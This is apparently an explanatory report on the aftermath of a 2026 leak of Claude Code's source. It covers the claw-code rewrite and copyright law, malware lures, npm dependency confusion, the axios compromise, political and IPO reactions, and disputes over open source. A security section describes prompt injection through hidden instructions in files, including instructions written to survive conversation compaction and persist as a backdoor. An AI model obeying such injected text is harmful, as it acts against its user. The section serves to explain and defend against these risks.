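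GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) calls a different project, the personal AI assistant OpenClaw, the fastest-growing in the site's history. OpenClaw took 64 days to reach 50,000 stars but had about 388,000 by late August, so GitHub must be judging by something other than growth in the first days. On 2 September, Star History listed eight software projects with more than 200,000 stars. They included OpenCode, which some reports confused with claw-code, but not claw-code itself. Claw-code may well have passed 50,000 and 100,000 stars faster than any project before it, but the leak gave it a head start.

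### Ideas, expression and the clean room

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the underlying idea or method. In software, this means it protects the written code but not what the code does. For example, anyone may write a different program that, like Claude Code, asks for permission before it takes a risky action.

A program's structure is harder to classify, because it can be partly expression and partly a practical necessity. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court set out a three-step test. The court first breaks the original program into levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines of code. At each level, it sets aside whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, choices dictated by efficiency, and public-domain material. It then compares what is left with the other program.

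The owner has to prove two things, as Gregg and Koustenis (2026), in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, explain for the law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman. The defendant must have actually copied the work, and the result must be substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. A clean room is a way to show that neither happened. Reed Smith's *Clean Room Coding in the Age of AI* describes the usual procedure:

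1. One team studies the existing program and writes a specification of what it does, without including any of its code.
2. A second team, whose members have never seen the code, writes a new program from the specification alone.
3. Both teams keep records, which the company can later use as evidence of independent work.

Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to clone the software that starts an IBM PC. Altai used a version of it after discovering that an employee had copied code from Computer Associates. The company locked the copied code away and had other programmers write a replacement. A court found that the replacement did not infringe copyright.

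Jin's page calls claw-code "a clean-room Python rewrite", but the project did not keep the writer of the new code from seeing the original. Jin writes that he "originally studied the exposed codebase", and that the session with Codex began with "reading the original harness structure". The program also has a command, parity-audit, that compares the port with a local copy of the leaked files. The rewrite would not have been clean-room even if Jin had read none of the code, because the AI tool that wrote it received the leaked source as input, according to Gregg and Koustenis.

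That doesn't prove infringement. Programmers had the same argument earlier in March over chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's encoding. Its maintainer used Claude to rewrite the library in about five days and released the new version under a less restrictive licence. The maintainer had worked with the old code for more than a decade, which a critic quoted by Willison said ruled out a clean-room rewrite. The maintainer agreed that the separation from the old code was missing but called the clean-room method "a means to an end, not the end itself".

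The maintainer was right about the law, since infringement depends on what ends up in the new program. But the chardet rewrite had much better evidence to support it than claw-code does. According to Reed Smith, Claude worked from a design document in an empty repository, with instructions not to look at the old source, and the result was less than 1.3% similar to earlier versions. Nobody has published such a comparison for claw-code. Jenkins reports that the project claims independent audits found no Anthropic code in it, but objects that this claim remains legally untested without a direct comparison.

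### Is claw-code an independent work?

In a 31 March post reproduced by IBTimes UK, Gergely Orosz, the newsletter writer who later condemned the takedown, wrote that the repository was a Python rewrite of the code "and so it violates no copyright & cannot be taken down!" wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* gives the reasoning for this view, which is that the rewrites are new code in a new language and copyright does not protect the architecture they share with the original.

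There are good arguments for this view. The Rust version is about a twenty-fifth the length of Claude Code, so it can't reproduce most of the original in any detail. The first Python version consisted largely of lists of names, which copyright does not protect individually. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled that Google's reuse of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java interfaces, which name and organize functions that programmers call, was fair use because Google had written the working code behind them itself. Fair use is an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

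But US law also gives the owner control over derivative works, and translations are a standard example. Gregg and Koustenis warn that changing the programming language does not automatically defeat a claim, because courts look past the literal text to structure and organization. Jin's page helps Anthropic on this point because it says the port "mirrors" the original's top-level files, subsystem names, and command and tool inventories, and describes a closer match as progress.

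Jenkins suggests that claw-code probably lacks originality and is therefore a derivative work, but this conflates two questions. Jin can claim copyright in claw-code only if a human contributed enough to it. Whether claw-code took protected expression from Anthropic doesn't depend on whether it has a human author.

Copying code during a rewrite can also infringe, even if none of that code survives in the final product. Jin had the leaked files on his computer and published them before replacing them. Publishing them is the easiest part to condemn, since nirholas did the same thing. For the copying needed to make the port, Jenkins points to two older cases, involving Sega and Sony, in which courts allowed companies to copy software while working out how to make compatible products. Claw-code can use Anthropic's models, but Jin could have learned how to connect to them from public documentation.

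A recent decision makes this defence look weaker. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reports that on 29 September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. Madigan writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and has an interest in reading the ruling broadly. Ross's tool was not a generative model, and Jin gave code to an already trained model rather than training one. But both used a company's own material to build a substitute for its product.

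Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had ruled for the makers of an AI coding tool two weeks earlier. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, explains for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the court refused to extend Section 1202 of the DMCA, which forbids stripping copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove* sums up the holding in its title, that GitHub's Copilot "Creates New Code, Not Stripped Copies". By the same logic, Anthropic could hardly accuse Jin of removing its copyright notices by having Codex write new code. Anthropic cited the ruling in its own defence against the music publishers. The ruling does not decide whether the new code is too similar to the old.

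The first Python version would probably survive a lawsuit because it contained so little. The Rust version is harder to judge without comparing the two programs, and Gregg and Koustenis wrote in April that no court had ruled on whether an AI port can count as independent creation. Orosz was wrong on the practical point. Anthropic could have had claw-code disabled, at least for a time, by sending a properly completed takedown notice, as it had done in March 2025 with a coding assistant that used extracted Claude Code source.

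### How little effort a port now takes

Orosz also called the rewrite "either brilliant or scary", and its speed is a reason to think it is both. Reed Smith explains that a proper clean room used to need two teams and lawyers, and often took months or years. That expense gave software owners protection that the law did not, because for most companies a licence was cheaper than a rewrite. The legal rules haven't changed, but a developer with AI agents can do the work in days.

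Claw-code is a weaker example of this than its fame suggests. Gregg and Koustenis write of "512,000 lines of proprietary code, rewritten and published to the world" before Anthropic's lawyers could act, but by then Jin had published only a set of lists and an unfinished Rust program. Chardet is much smaller, but its maintainer produced a complete replacement that was reportedly faster and more accurate than the old version. If large programs can be rewritten to that standard, owners will have to rely more on contracts, patents and secrecy, as Reed Smith advises. They will also rely more on improving the original faster than others can copy it.

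### Who wrote Claude Code?

All of this assumes that Anthropic owns a copyright in Claude Code. After the leak, many people doubted that it does, because Boris Cherny had said that Claude wrote all of his recent contributions. The rest of the team also used Claude heavily. In the conference talk *Engineering at AI Speed*, Wolff, one of the program's engineers, says the team ships 90% of its production code with its own AI tools.

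US copyright requires a human author. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with an AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the claim in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler had named no human author, so the ruling doesn't settle how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI for it to be copyrighted.

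The US Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report. It said that authors don't lose copyright by using AI as a tool, but that with current technology a prompt alone doesn't give the user enough control over the result to be its author. A person can still own what they add by editing the output or by creatively selecting and arranging it. The Office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, when it protected the human-made text and arrangement of words and images but not the individual pictures.

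Venable applies the same distinction to software. Code that an AI largely created gets no protection, but a programmer's selection, arrangement and editing may. So the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of Claude Code is free to copy, because an engineer who rewrites half of Claude's draft has still used Claude to produce it. Cherny's statement also covers only one person's recent work, and the program had been public for more than a year by the time of the leak.

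The kind of work the engineers contributed matters as much as the amount. Wolff says that as AI takes over writing code, the difficult part becomes deciding on the architecture. This is skilled human work, but many such decisions are ideas or methods, which copyright doesn't protect. Claude writes the actual lines, the part of a program that most clearly counts as expression. Anthropic's engineers may therefore be doing most of the thinking but comparatively little of what the law counts as authorship.

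Even so, Anthropic probably owns enough to act against people who repost the whole program. Someone who copies all 1,900 files copies every part that a human wrote or edited, along with any creative arrangement of the rest. Authorship is a bigger problem if someone takes a single function that Claude wrote with little human editing, because there may be nothing in it to protect. A port is between these two cases. It doesn't reuse the original lines, so Anthropic would have to base its claim on the program's structure and show that humans designed it and that their choices were not purely practical.

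Before suing, Anthropic would have to register its copyright if it hasn't already, and the Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. In a lawsuit, the defendant would certainly quote Cherny and could demand to see Anthropic's change history, which would show who wrote what.

The same rule applies to claw-code. Star History's page shows that UltraWorkers offers it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse code if they keep the copyright notice. But the project advertises that AI agents developed and maintain it "with no human intervention". If that is literally true, the new code may have no copyright to license, and people could reuse it without keeping the notice.

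### Trade secrets

Trade secret law doesn't require human authorship, so it seems to suit AI-written code better than copyright law does. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the information is valuable because others don't know it. Gregg and Koustenis point out that a rewrite can avoid copyright infringement and still misuse a trade secret. In *Altai*, the appeals court cleared the new program of copyright infringement but sent the trade secret claims back for reconsideration.

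The law also covers some secrets learned by accident. A person who uses one can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was a trade secret and that they had it only because of a mistake. Jin knew the code had leaked and says so in the first lines of his account.

Anthropic would still have a difficult case. It had exposed Claude Code's source by the same kind of mistake in February 2025, which makes it harder to argue that its precautions were reasonable. By the time Jin started work, a public post had been linking to the files for hours. Venable notes that wide disclosure can end trade secret protection. Within days, the press had described the unreleased features, which were probably the most valuable secrets in the code. Other parts, such as the instructions to the model, had never been secret. Anthropic can still protect whatever did not leak, including the models and the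 features it has built since.

### Why Anthropic left claw-code alone

There is no public sign that Anthropic acted against claw-code. Gregg and Koustenis found no lawsuit over the rewrite as of 8 April, Jenkins wrote on 30 April that "For now, Claw-Code remains", and the project was still on GitHub in June. Gregg and Koustenis also describe the rewrite as different enough "to survive a copyright takedown", which is misleading because Anthropic's notice named other repositories and claw-code never faced a takedown.

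Anthropic hasn't explained its decision, but it had several reasons for restraint. It had just apologized for disabling thousands of innocent repositories, and taking down the most popular project to come out of the leak would have revived the controversy. By May, a takedown would have achieved little, since the project was gaining fewer than a hundred new stars a week. A lawsuit was riskier. To win, Anthropic would have had to prove in open court how much of Claude Code its own engineers had written, and if that share was too small, its claim against every other copy could have been weakened. It has three years from an infringement to sue, so it could still change its mind.

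## Malware lures and warnings about security

Claw-code became popular because many people wanted a version of the leaked program they could run. Criminals were also offering one within a day of Chaofan Shou's post, but their download installed software that steals passwords.

### The fake leak on GitHub

Zscaler, a security company, found a malware lure while monitoring GitHub for threats. An account called idbzoomh had posted a repository that supposedly contained the leaked source, rebuilt into a working program with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. The repository appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reported the find on 3 April.

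The offer was timely because Claude subscribers had been complaining about their usage limits for days. But changing the program on a user's computer can't remove those limits, because Anthropic enforces them on its own servers.

The archive contained a Windows program, ClaudeCode_x64.exe, which installed two pieces of malware. Vidar steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the session tokens that keep a browser logged in to websites. GhostSocks lets criminals send internet traffic through the victim's computer, so that it seems to come from an ordinary home. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* reports a third, PureLog Stealer, which steals Chrome passwords and wallets and runs entirely in memory to avoid detection.

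TrendAI's longer analysis, *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, explains how the installer worked. The installer first looked for signs that it was on a security researcher's test machine and quit if it found any. Otherwise, it posed as a graphics driver update and turned off parts of Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Vidar then looked up the address of the criminals' server on a Steam profile and a Telegram channel, so the criminals could switch servers without changing the malware.

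TrendAI thinks the same group had probably been spreading this malware since February, before the leak, under more than 25 brand names, including GitHub Copilot, a Bloomberg terminal and a voice changer. One earlier lure was a fake download of Claude Opus 4.6. TrendAI wrote that the group "needed the hype" around the leak, and it had no use for Anthropic's source code itself.

Trend Micro dates the first malicious file to 2:05 pm Pacific time on 31 March, about 13 hours after Shou's post. GitHub blocked the idbzoomh account, but the repository continued under a nearly identical name. On 7 April it had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, and the latest version of the file had 533 downloads.

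The only download count, 533, is a poor guide to the number of victims. The true number of downloads is higher, because the criminals had replaced the file at least twice, erasing the counts for earlier versions. But security researchers and automatic scanners must have made some of the 533 downloads, and the malware could infect only Windows computers on which someone ran the program. The number of forks is an even poorer guide, because GitHub doesn't copy a project's release files into a fork. Neither Zscaler nor Trend Micro reported how many computers the malware had infected.

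Zscaler warned that thousands of repositories held the leaked code or derivatives of it, and that criminals were already planting malicious versions among them. A scan by TrendAI suggests that malicious repositories were rare. TrendAI found 104 repositories that were created within seven days of the leak and contained related keywords, and confirmed that two were malicious. Zscaler had examined both, and the download button in the second did nothing. The scan could have missed malicious repositories with other names, but the danger that the two companies documented came mainly from one repository that ranked highly on Google.

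### The empty packages on npm

Developers who tried to build Claude Code from the leaked files risked a different attack, called dependency confusion. The source relied on several internal modules that Anthropic had never published on npm. Someone who got an error about a missing module might try to install it from npm by name, and would then get whatever the first person to register that name had uploaded.

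Clément Dumas, a security researcher, warned on X that a user called pacifier136 had begun registering the names. PiunikaWeb reported two packages, published from a throwaway email address, and The Hacker News later listed five, including audio-capture-napi and url-handler-napi. All were empty. Dumas expected their owner to wait until enough people had installed them and then add malicious code in an update. He directed developers to harmless substitutes.

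The Hacker News first presented the packages as the work of attackers. In an update on 3 April, it wrote that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names to keep criminals from using them. The article gives no evidence, and a throwaway address is an odd choice for a company protecting its own software. Still, a company reserving names would publish empty packages, and there is no report that any of the five turned malicious. Dumas was right about the danger, but these packages are weak evidence that anyone exploited it.

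At least one package of this kind did cause harm. According to OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software, an npm package that imitated an internal Anthropic name searched the computer for passwords, access keys and similar secrets and sent them to an outside address. The package was labeled a "dependency confusion PoC" (proof of concept), but a proof of concept doesn't need to collect real credentials. It is unclear whether the package's author took the name from the leaked code.

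### The attack on axios

The most serious npm attack of 31 March hit axios, a library that programs use to send requests over the web. The attack had nothing to do with Anthropic. Tenable, a security company, says axios is downloaded more than 100 million times a week.

According to Datadog Security Labs, an attacker took over the npm account of an axios maintainer and published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 at 01:00. In version 1.14.1, the attacker left the axios code unchanged and only added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, which npm installs automatically along with axios. The dependency contained a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says that the malicious code ran as soon as someone installed either version and stole cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials.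 The versions were available until about 03:29 UTC.

People easily confused the two events, which involved the same registry on the same date and affected many of the same developers. An advisory from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) combined them in one recovery plan, which told readers to install a verified version of axios and a version of Claude Code without the source map. Installing the verified axios could remove malware, but replacing Claude Code did nothing for users' security, because the source map was harmless to the people who had it on their computers.

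Zscaler called the axios attack separate from the leak but wrote that the two "coincided exactly". However, the attack took place on the evening of 30 March in the United States, and the malicious versions had been gone from npm for almost five hours when Shou posted at 08:23 UTC. Anyone who went to npm because of the post was therefore too late to download the malicious axios there.

The attack put at risk anyone whose computer installed axios during those three hours, for any project. InfoQ wrote that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code from npm in that period "may have pulled in" the trojan, because the program depends on axios. This is possible but unproven, since compressed programs like Claude Code often already contain the libraries they use, so npm would not need to download them separately. Installing Claude Code at other times did not expose people to this attack.

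Many projects accept any recent version of a library, so the same command could install a safe axios at midnight and a malicious one half an hour later. Nassri (2026), in *The Hidden Blast Radius of the Axios Compromise*, says this dependence on timing makes exposure harder to detect. Developers could check whether they were affected by searching a project's lockfile, which records the exact versions installed, for the two bad versions or for plain-crypto-js. TechSpot relayed advice that anyone who found any of these should replace every password and key on the machine and reinstall its operating system.

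TechSpot also reported that Anthropic was steering users away from npm and towards its own installer, which delivers Claude Code as a single program. The installer protects them from attacks on other people's npm packages, but they still depend on Anthropic to check its own releases.

### What attackers could learn from the code

The fake downloads exploited only the leak's fame. Security companies also worried about what a capable attacker could learn from the source itself.

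Claude Code often reads files written by strangers, and an instruction hidden in one of them can trick the model into doing something the user never asked for, which is called prompt injection. Such an instruction may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Straiker, an AI security company quoted by The Hacker News, warned that attackers could now study the shortening process and write instructions that survive it, "effectively persisting a backdoor across an arbitrarily long session".

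Zscaler was more concerned about flaws that were already known. Some let the settings files in a malicious project run commands on a developer's computer or steal the key to their Anthropic account. With the source, an attacker could see how the program handles such files and write a more reliable attack. Both warnings were predictions, not reports of actual attacks. Researchers reported a flaw in the program's permission checks soon after the leak, though they may not have needed the leaked source to find it.

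The opposing argument, long made in open-source software, is that if everyone can read the code, more people will find its faults and the owner will have to fix them. OpenAI publishes the source of Codex, so a coding agent's source clearly doesn't have to be secret. The leak also gave this view some support, since a Reddit user with no special expertise used the source to find a costly caching fault.

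Michael Bell, the founder of the security firm Suzu Labs, warned in comments to CPO Magazine that the code sends device IDs, email addresses and other details to Anthropic at startup, before the user types anything. He said certain settings can extend the collection to file contents and entire conversations. The leak also made this easier for customers to find out, and they have good reason to want to know. The code shows what the program can collect, but not how often anyone used the wider settings.

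Bell also tied the finding to the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", saying, "This is what that risk looks like in code." But as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, the label came out of a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

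A leak is a worse way to get code audited than deliberate publication. An open-source project invites people to study its code and submit fixes. After the leak, Anthropic was having copies removed, and Zscaler advised companies not to download, build or run the code. The advice was sensible, but it discouraged law-abiding people from studying the code without deterring criminals.

Even so, the leak probably helped attackers only modestly. They could already take apart the compressed program, so the leak mainly saved them time. Individual lines of the leaked version also went out of date quickly, but the design of the permissions and memory changes more slowly, so knowledge of it will stay useful for longer.

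Advisers at the research firm IANS thought other companies should respond to the leak by controlling software releases and developers' computers more strictly and paying closer attention to the risks of relying on AI suppliers (*Anthropic's Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals*, 2026).

### The letter from Congress

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who works on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 2 April. Axios obtained the letter and reported on it in *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026). Gottheimer opened by supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, then argued that the leaks were a matter of national security because the government relies on Claude. "If it is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge," he wrote.

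He asked Amodei to explain the leaks and why the company had weakened some of its internal safety rules. He also asked what Claude can do, how people might misuse it and how vulnerable it was to further outside attacks. He feared that hackers would use Mythos, the unreleased model that Anthropic had exposed the week before, and urged the company to do everything it could to stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from distilling its models.

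The fear that someone would replicate Claude was largely misplaced, because the leak contained the harness and not the model. Gottheimer's concern about distillation was better founded, because the leak had exposed Anthropic's decoy tools.

Axios printed a company statement beside the letter, but Anthropic had issued it two days earlier, on the day of the leak, and it answered none of these questions. A later press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office (2026), dated 18 May, has a headline that begins *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic*, but it concerns another letter and does not mention the source code leak. Anthropic had given about forty companies access to Mythos so that they could find weaknesses in their software, under agreements that stopped them from sharing what they found. Gottheimer objected, and Anthropic relaxed the agreements.

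### Doubts before the stock market listing

The leak came at an awkward time for Anthropic because, Business Standard reported, Claude Code's growing revenue was key to the company's hopes of going public within the year. Axios questioned the company's security, as did Ghaffary and Anderson in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*, a report for Bloomberg.

DigitalToday, a Korean technology site, relayed another outlet's view that repeated incidents could count against Anthropic when it went public. Investors would want to know whether the company had fixed its release process, regained business customers' trust and found an effective legal response to the rewrites. These questions were reasonable, but the article gave no evidence that any investor had changed their mind.

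On 2 June, two months after the leak, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, gave Anthropic 9.2 out of 10 for the quality of its revenue. Anthropic had announced the day before that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. PitchBook estimated that existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. This figure can't show how customers reacted to the leak, because it covers the whole company and much of the growth came before March. PitchBook also cautioned that three of the five parts of its overall score depended on information Anthropic had not yet disclosed.

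Anthropic's full prospectus became public on 26 October, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. According to Nolan, one warning is that Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code, and that a misbehaving model could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". Critics had made a similar complaint after the leak.

The listing went ahead in November 2026. By then, the company had new models and much higher revenue, so it's impossible to separate the leak's effect on the price investors paid from the effects of everything else that had happened since March.

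## The resurfaced interview story and Anthropic's attitude to open source

While the leak was in the news, people began sharing an old account of a job interview at Anthropic. An anonymous candidate said the company had turned them down after they spoke up for open-source software, which anyone may read, change and redistribute. The interview had nothing to do with the leak, and nobody has verified the account. But many developers were ready to believe it because they already resented Anthropic for keeping Claude Code closed-source and for restricting how subscribers could use Claude.

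### The candidate's account

The story comes from *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online*, an article on the Indian news site Republic World that describes reports of the leak as that day's news. By the candidate's account, the interview began with their past projects, infrastructure work and approach to solving problems, then turned midway to open source and the philosophy of AI. The candidate said that improvements to infrastructure and tools should ideally benefit all developers and not just one company, a view they thought was uncontroversial.

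The candidate wrote that the recruiter reacted strongly and seemed to regard Anthropic as one of the few organizations that took the long-term risks of AI seriously. "I was genuinely culture/value shocked," the candidate added. They felt the recruiter was testing their views more than their skills. Anthropic rejected them, and the feedback reportedly asked them to "reflect" and consider reconnecting later.

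Republic World does not name the forum, date the original post or identify the posts that revived it. It says the story was circulating widely but gives no view or vote counts, so the dispute could have involved a few dozen people or thousands.

Republic World's story may have originated in a post on 1point3acres, a forum where many Chinese-speaking engineers in North America exchange interview reports. The post, *Anthropic HR Screen Interview Experience for Software Engineer Role*, describes a first call with a recruiter about a job in pretraining infrastructure, the systems that run the main stage of a model's training. Its summary mentions a discussion of open source and AI safety. The topics and the type of work match Republic World's story, but the summary doesn't include a date or the interview's outcome, so the match is only probable.

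Even if the post is genuine, it gives only one side of a conversation. Anthropic had not responded to the claims when Republic World published them. The candidate could not see the recruiter's notes or the other applications, so they could not know whether the disagreement caused the rejection that followed. The job may have gone to someone with more experience.

### The argument over hiring for values

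Some people discussing the story said that companies working on advanced AI increasingly hire for agreement about safety and control as well as for technical ability. Others replied that one interview can't define a company's hiring culture and that questions about AI ethics are now standard in the industry. A company may reasonably screen for values, but a single anonymous post is poor evidence of how Anthropic does it.

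There is a good case for screening. Anthropic says it may have to give up revenue for the sake of safety, and staff who thought the risks were imaginary would resist such decisions. But recruiters could start to treat any disagreement as a lack of concern about safety, even though someone can take the risks of AI very seriously and still want companies to share their developer tools.

The type of tool also matters, because a coding tool is fairly harmless to share, while better pretraining infrastructure helps whoever has it build more powerful models. If the 1point3acres post is the original, the candidate was telling a company worried about a race to build powerful AI that it should ideally give its competitors faster ways to train models. The recruiter might reasonably have wanted to discuss that at length, and the candidate might have mistaken the discussion for hostility.

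### How Anthropic interviews

On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic advises anyone who has contributed to open source to "put that at the top of your resume." Anthropic is therefore unlikely to reject people simply for being involved in open source. The candidate's story could still be true, because a recruiter can value open-source work as proof of skill but dislike the opinion that Anthropic should share its own tools.

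Open-source work also doesn't guarantee a job. In August 2025 developers argued about the maintainer of enigo, a library that lets programs control a mouse and keyboard. According to AI Paper Delta's *I gave the AI arms and legs then it rejected me*, Anthropic used enigo in the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, but rejected the maintainer's job application. A commenter on Hacker News complained that the company "didn't even bother to give an interview" and called such developers "unpaid stepping stones". Another pointed out that the maintainer was proud to see a hobby project so widely used. Most open-source licences allow a company to profit from someone's free work without hiring them. The case is not evidence that Anthropic holds open-source views against applicants.

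The careers page also casts some doubt on the request to "reflect", because Anthropic says there that it is "not able to provide feedback on resumes or interviews." But that wording is from November 2026, and the company may have had a different practice when the interview took place. The recruiter's "reflect and reconnect" could also be a clumsy version of Anthropic's invitation to rejected applicants to try again after 12 months.

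Better evidence about the role of values comes from Axios' *Scoop*, a report on Anthropic's culture interview from before the company went public. Every candidate has one with an employee the company has nominated, who asks about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. One applicant was also asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. A user of Blind, an anonymous site for employees, had answered that they would not be happy and reported that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

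Two former employees told Axios that the stock question was not originally part of the interview, and posts on Blind suggest interviewers were asking it by 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said the company has had such an interview "since day one". *Mission as Management*, a blog post that draws on a profile in Time magazine, says interviewers must have worked at Anthropic for at least 30 days and completed training in several stages.

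Exponent, a company that coaches job applicants, says in its *Anthropic culture guide* that recruiters warn candidates they can pass the technical rounds and still be rejected on culture, but it gives no failure rate. IGotAnOffer, another coaching firm, says interviewers look at how Anthropic's values show up in a candidate's own reasoning, and reassures candidates that they "don't have to agree". Coaching firms benefit if an interview sounds difficult, but these two are consistent with Axios on the main point.

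None of this confirms that views on open source affect the result. Axios does not mention the subject, and Boris Cherny did not mention it at a conference in June when he listed what he looks for. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that he wanted generalists, people with low egos, and "empiricists" who will drop an idea when a customer shows them it is wrong.

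The candidate's disagreement was also with a recruiter, not with the trained employee who conducts the separate culture interview. In *Anthropic’s Interview Process & Questions*, the coaching firm Interviewing.io lists a 30-minute recruiter call as the first step for software engineers and calls it "non-trivial". Anthropic tells technical applicants to expect questions about what motivates them, so a recruiter could easily have raised AI safety on that call.

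The recruiter's reported attitude is believable too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, quotes the reasoning: "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it". A company that uses recruitment to put pressure on its rivals clearly thinks it has something to teach them, so the recruiter may well have been very sure of Anthropic's mission. Republic World's headline claims that supporting open source led to the rejection, but the only evidence for this is the candidate's impression.

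### The OpenCode dispute

Republic World attributes the story's return to the leak, which had drawn attention back to Anthropic. A dispute over the coding agent OpenCode probably contributed, because it had given developers a new reason to see Anthropic as hostile to open source.

OpenCode does much the same job as Claude Code, but its source is public and it can work with models from many companies. Until March 2026, users could log in with a Claude subscription, which costs between $20 and $200 a month, instead of paying by use. A Hacker News commenter estimated that the $200 plan could provide up to $5,000 worth of use at list prices. List prices include a profit, so Anthropic's own costs would have been lower, but the gap explains why people wanted to use their subscriptions in other tools and why Anthropic objected.

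Anthropic had first tried to stop this by technical means. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* explains that OpenCode got access by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. In early 2026, Anthropic blocked tools that did this. Thariq Shihipar gave technical instability as the main reason. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline of the dispute, quotes a statement in which he also said that the outside harnesses "create problems for users" and broke the terms of service.

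OpenAI saw an opportunity and, according to the same history, agreed in about February to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode and two other open-source agents, OpenHands and RooCode.

On 19 March, 12 days before the leak, Anthropic sent OpenCode a legal request. (*The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* says 10 days.) Dax Raad, OpenCode's creator, approved a change titled "anthropic legal requests". The removals included the login plugin, a file of instructions for Claude, and Anthropic's entry among the model providers, according to *Why Anthropic Sent a Legal Request to OpenCode* (Bob, 2026), which was written for a rival agent called gptme.

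Raad wrote that OpenCode's developers had tried to persuade Anthropic "to support developer choice" but that the company had "sent lawyers", according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Sends Lawyers to OpenCode, Killing Claude Max Plugin*. Raad's post drew 841,000 views, according to the developer blog post *OpenCode, Anthropic and the platform control question*. By 20 March the dispute was the top item on Hacker News, with 470 points and 378 comments. Bob counted 402 thumbs-down reactions to the change on GitHub by 21 March, and the later history lists 540 thumbs-down and 18 thumbs-up. Within a day other developers had released unofficial replacements for the plugin.

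Anthropic still allowed OpenCode to use Claude through API keys, which are billed by usage. Its documentation tells outside developers to use these keys and reserves the subscription login for Anthropic's own applications. On 4 April, four days after the leak, Anthropic formalized the rule by announcing that subscriptions no longer covered third-party tools.

Subscribers reasonably objected that their plans already had usage limits, so it should not matter which program used up the allowance. But a flat price depends on many subscribers never reaching their limits, and a program that runs automated tasks all day will use far more of the allowance than a person typing questions. Outside tools may also make poorer use of Anthropic's cache, which makes the same work more expensive. Anthropic was entitled to set these terms, but it could have avoided much of the anger by enforcing them before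 people had built their work around the login.

The dispute was about price and access, and Anthropic did not object to OpenCode publishing its own code. The interview candidate had asked a different question, whether companies should share their improvements, but readers who had just seen Raad defend "developer choice" against Anthropic's lawyers could easily connect the two. *OpenAI got its name right* (2026), a blog post of 6 April, linked the subscription rules with the GitHub takedowns and concluded that Anthropic's instinct was "to tightly control AI with closed models and proprietary tools." The blogger could accept this while Anthropic was one of several competitors but would not want it to get close to a monopoly.

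### The case for opening Claude Code

Theo Browne, whose fork had been included in the takedown, made the best-known argument for publishing the source. Kilo reports that Browne called keeping it closed "the biggest fumble in the AI era" and pointed to the caching bugs that were draining users' allowances. Browne argued that people could have easily found and fixed such bugs if the code had been on GitHub.

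The leak partly proved Browne right, because a Reddit user with the source soon fixed one of the bugs. Publishing the code would also have let people send Anthropic their fixes. But it would not have made every bug easy to find, since Anthropic's own engineers were slow to trace the worst one.

Kilo also argued that people who give an agent access to their code and credentials should be able to read every line it runs. Kilo promotes openness as an advantage of its own agent, but the hidden markers that users found in June strengthened its argument, because Anthropic would have struggled to keep such a feature in public code for three months.

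OpenAI's Codex, whose code was already public, was the obvious comparison. After the leak, Thibault Sottiaux of the Codex team joked that he had just discovered "our repo was public since 11 months ago". *Open is the moat*, a blog post written soon afterwards, credits Codex with 67,000 stars, more than 400 contributors and 2 million users, and argues that closed code isolates an AI company instead of protecting it.

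These figures show that a company can publish its coding agent's source code and still attract users, but not that publishing it attracts more. Claude Code had grown quickly with its source closed, and OpenAI's models and marketing would have brought Codex many of its users anyway.

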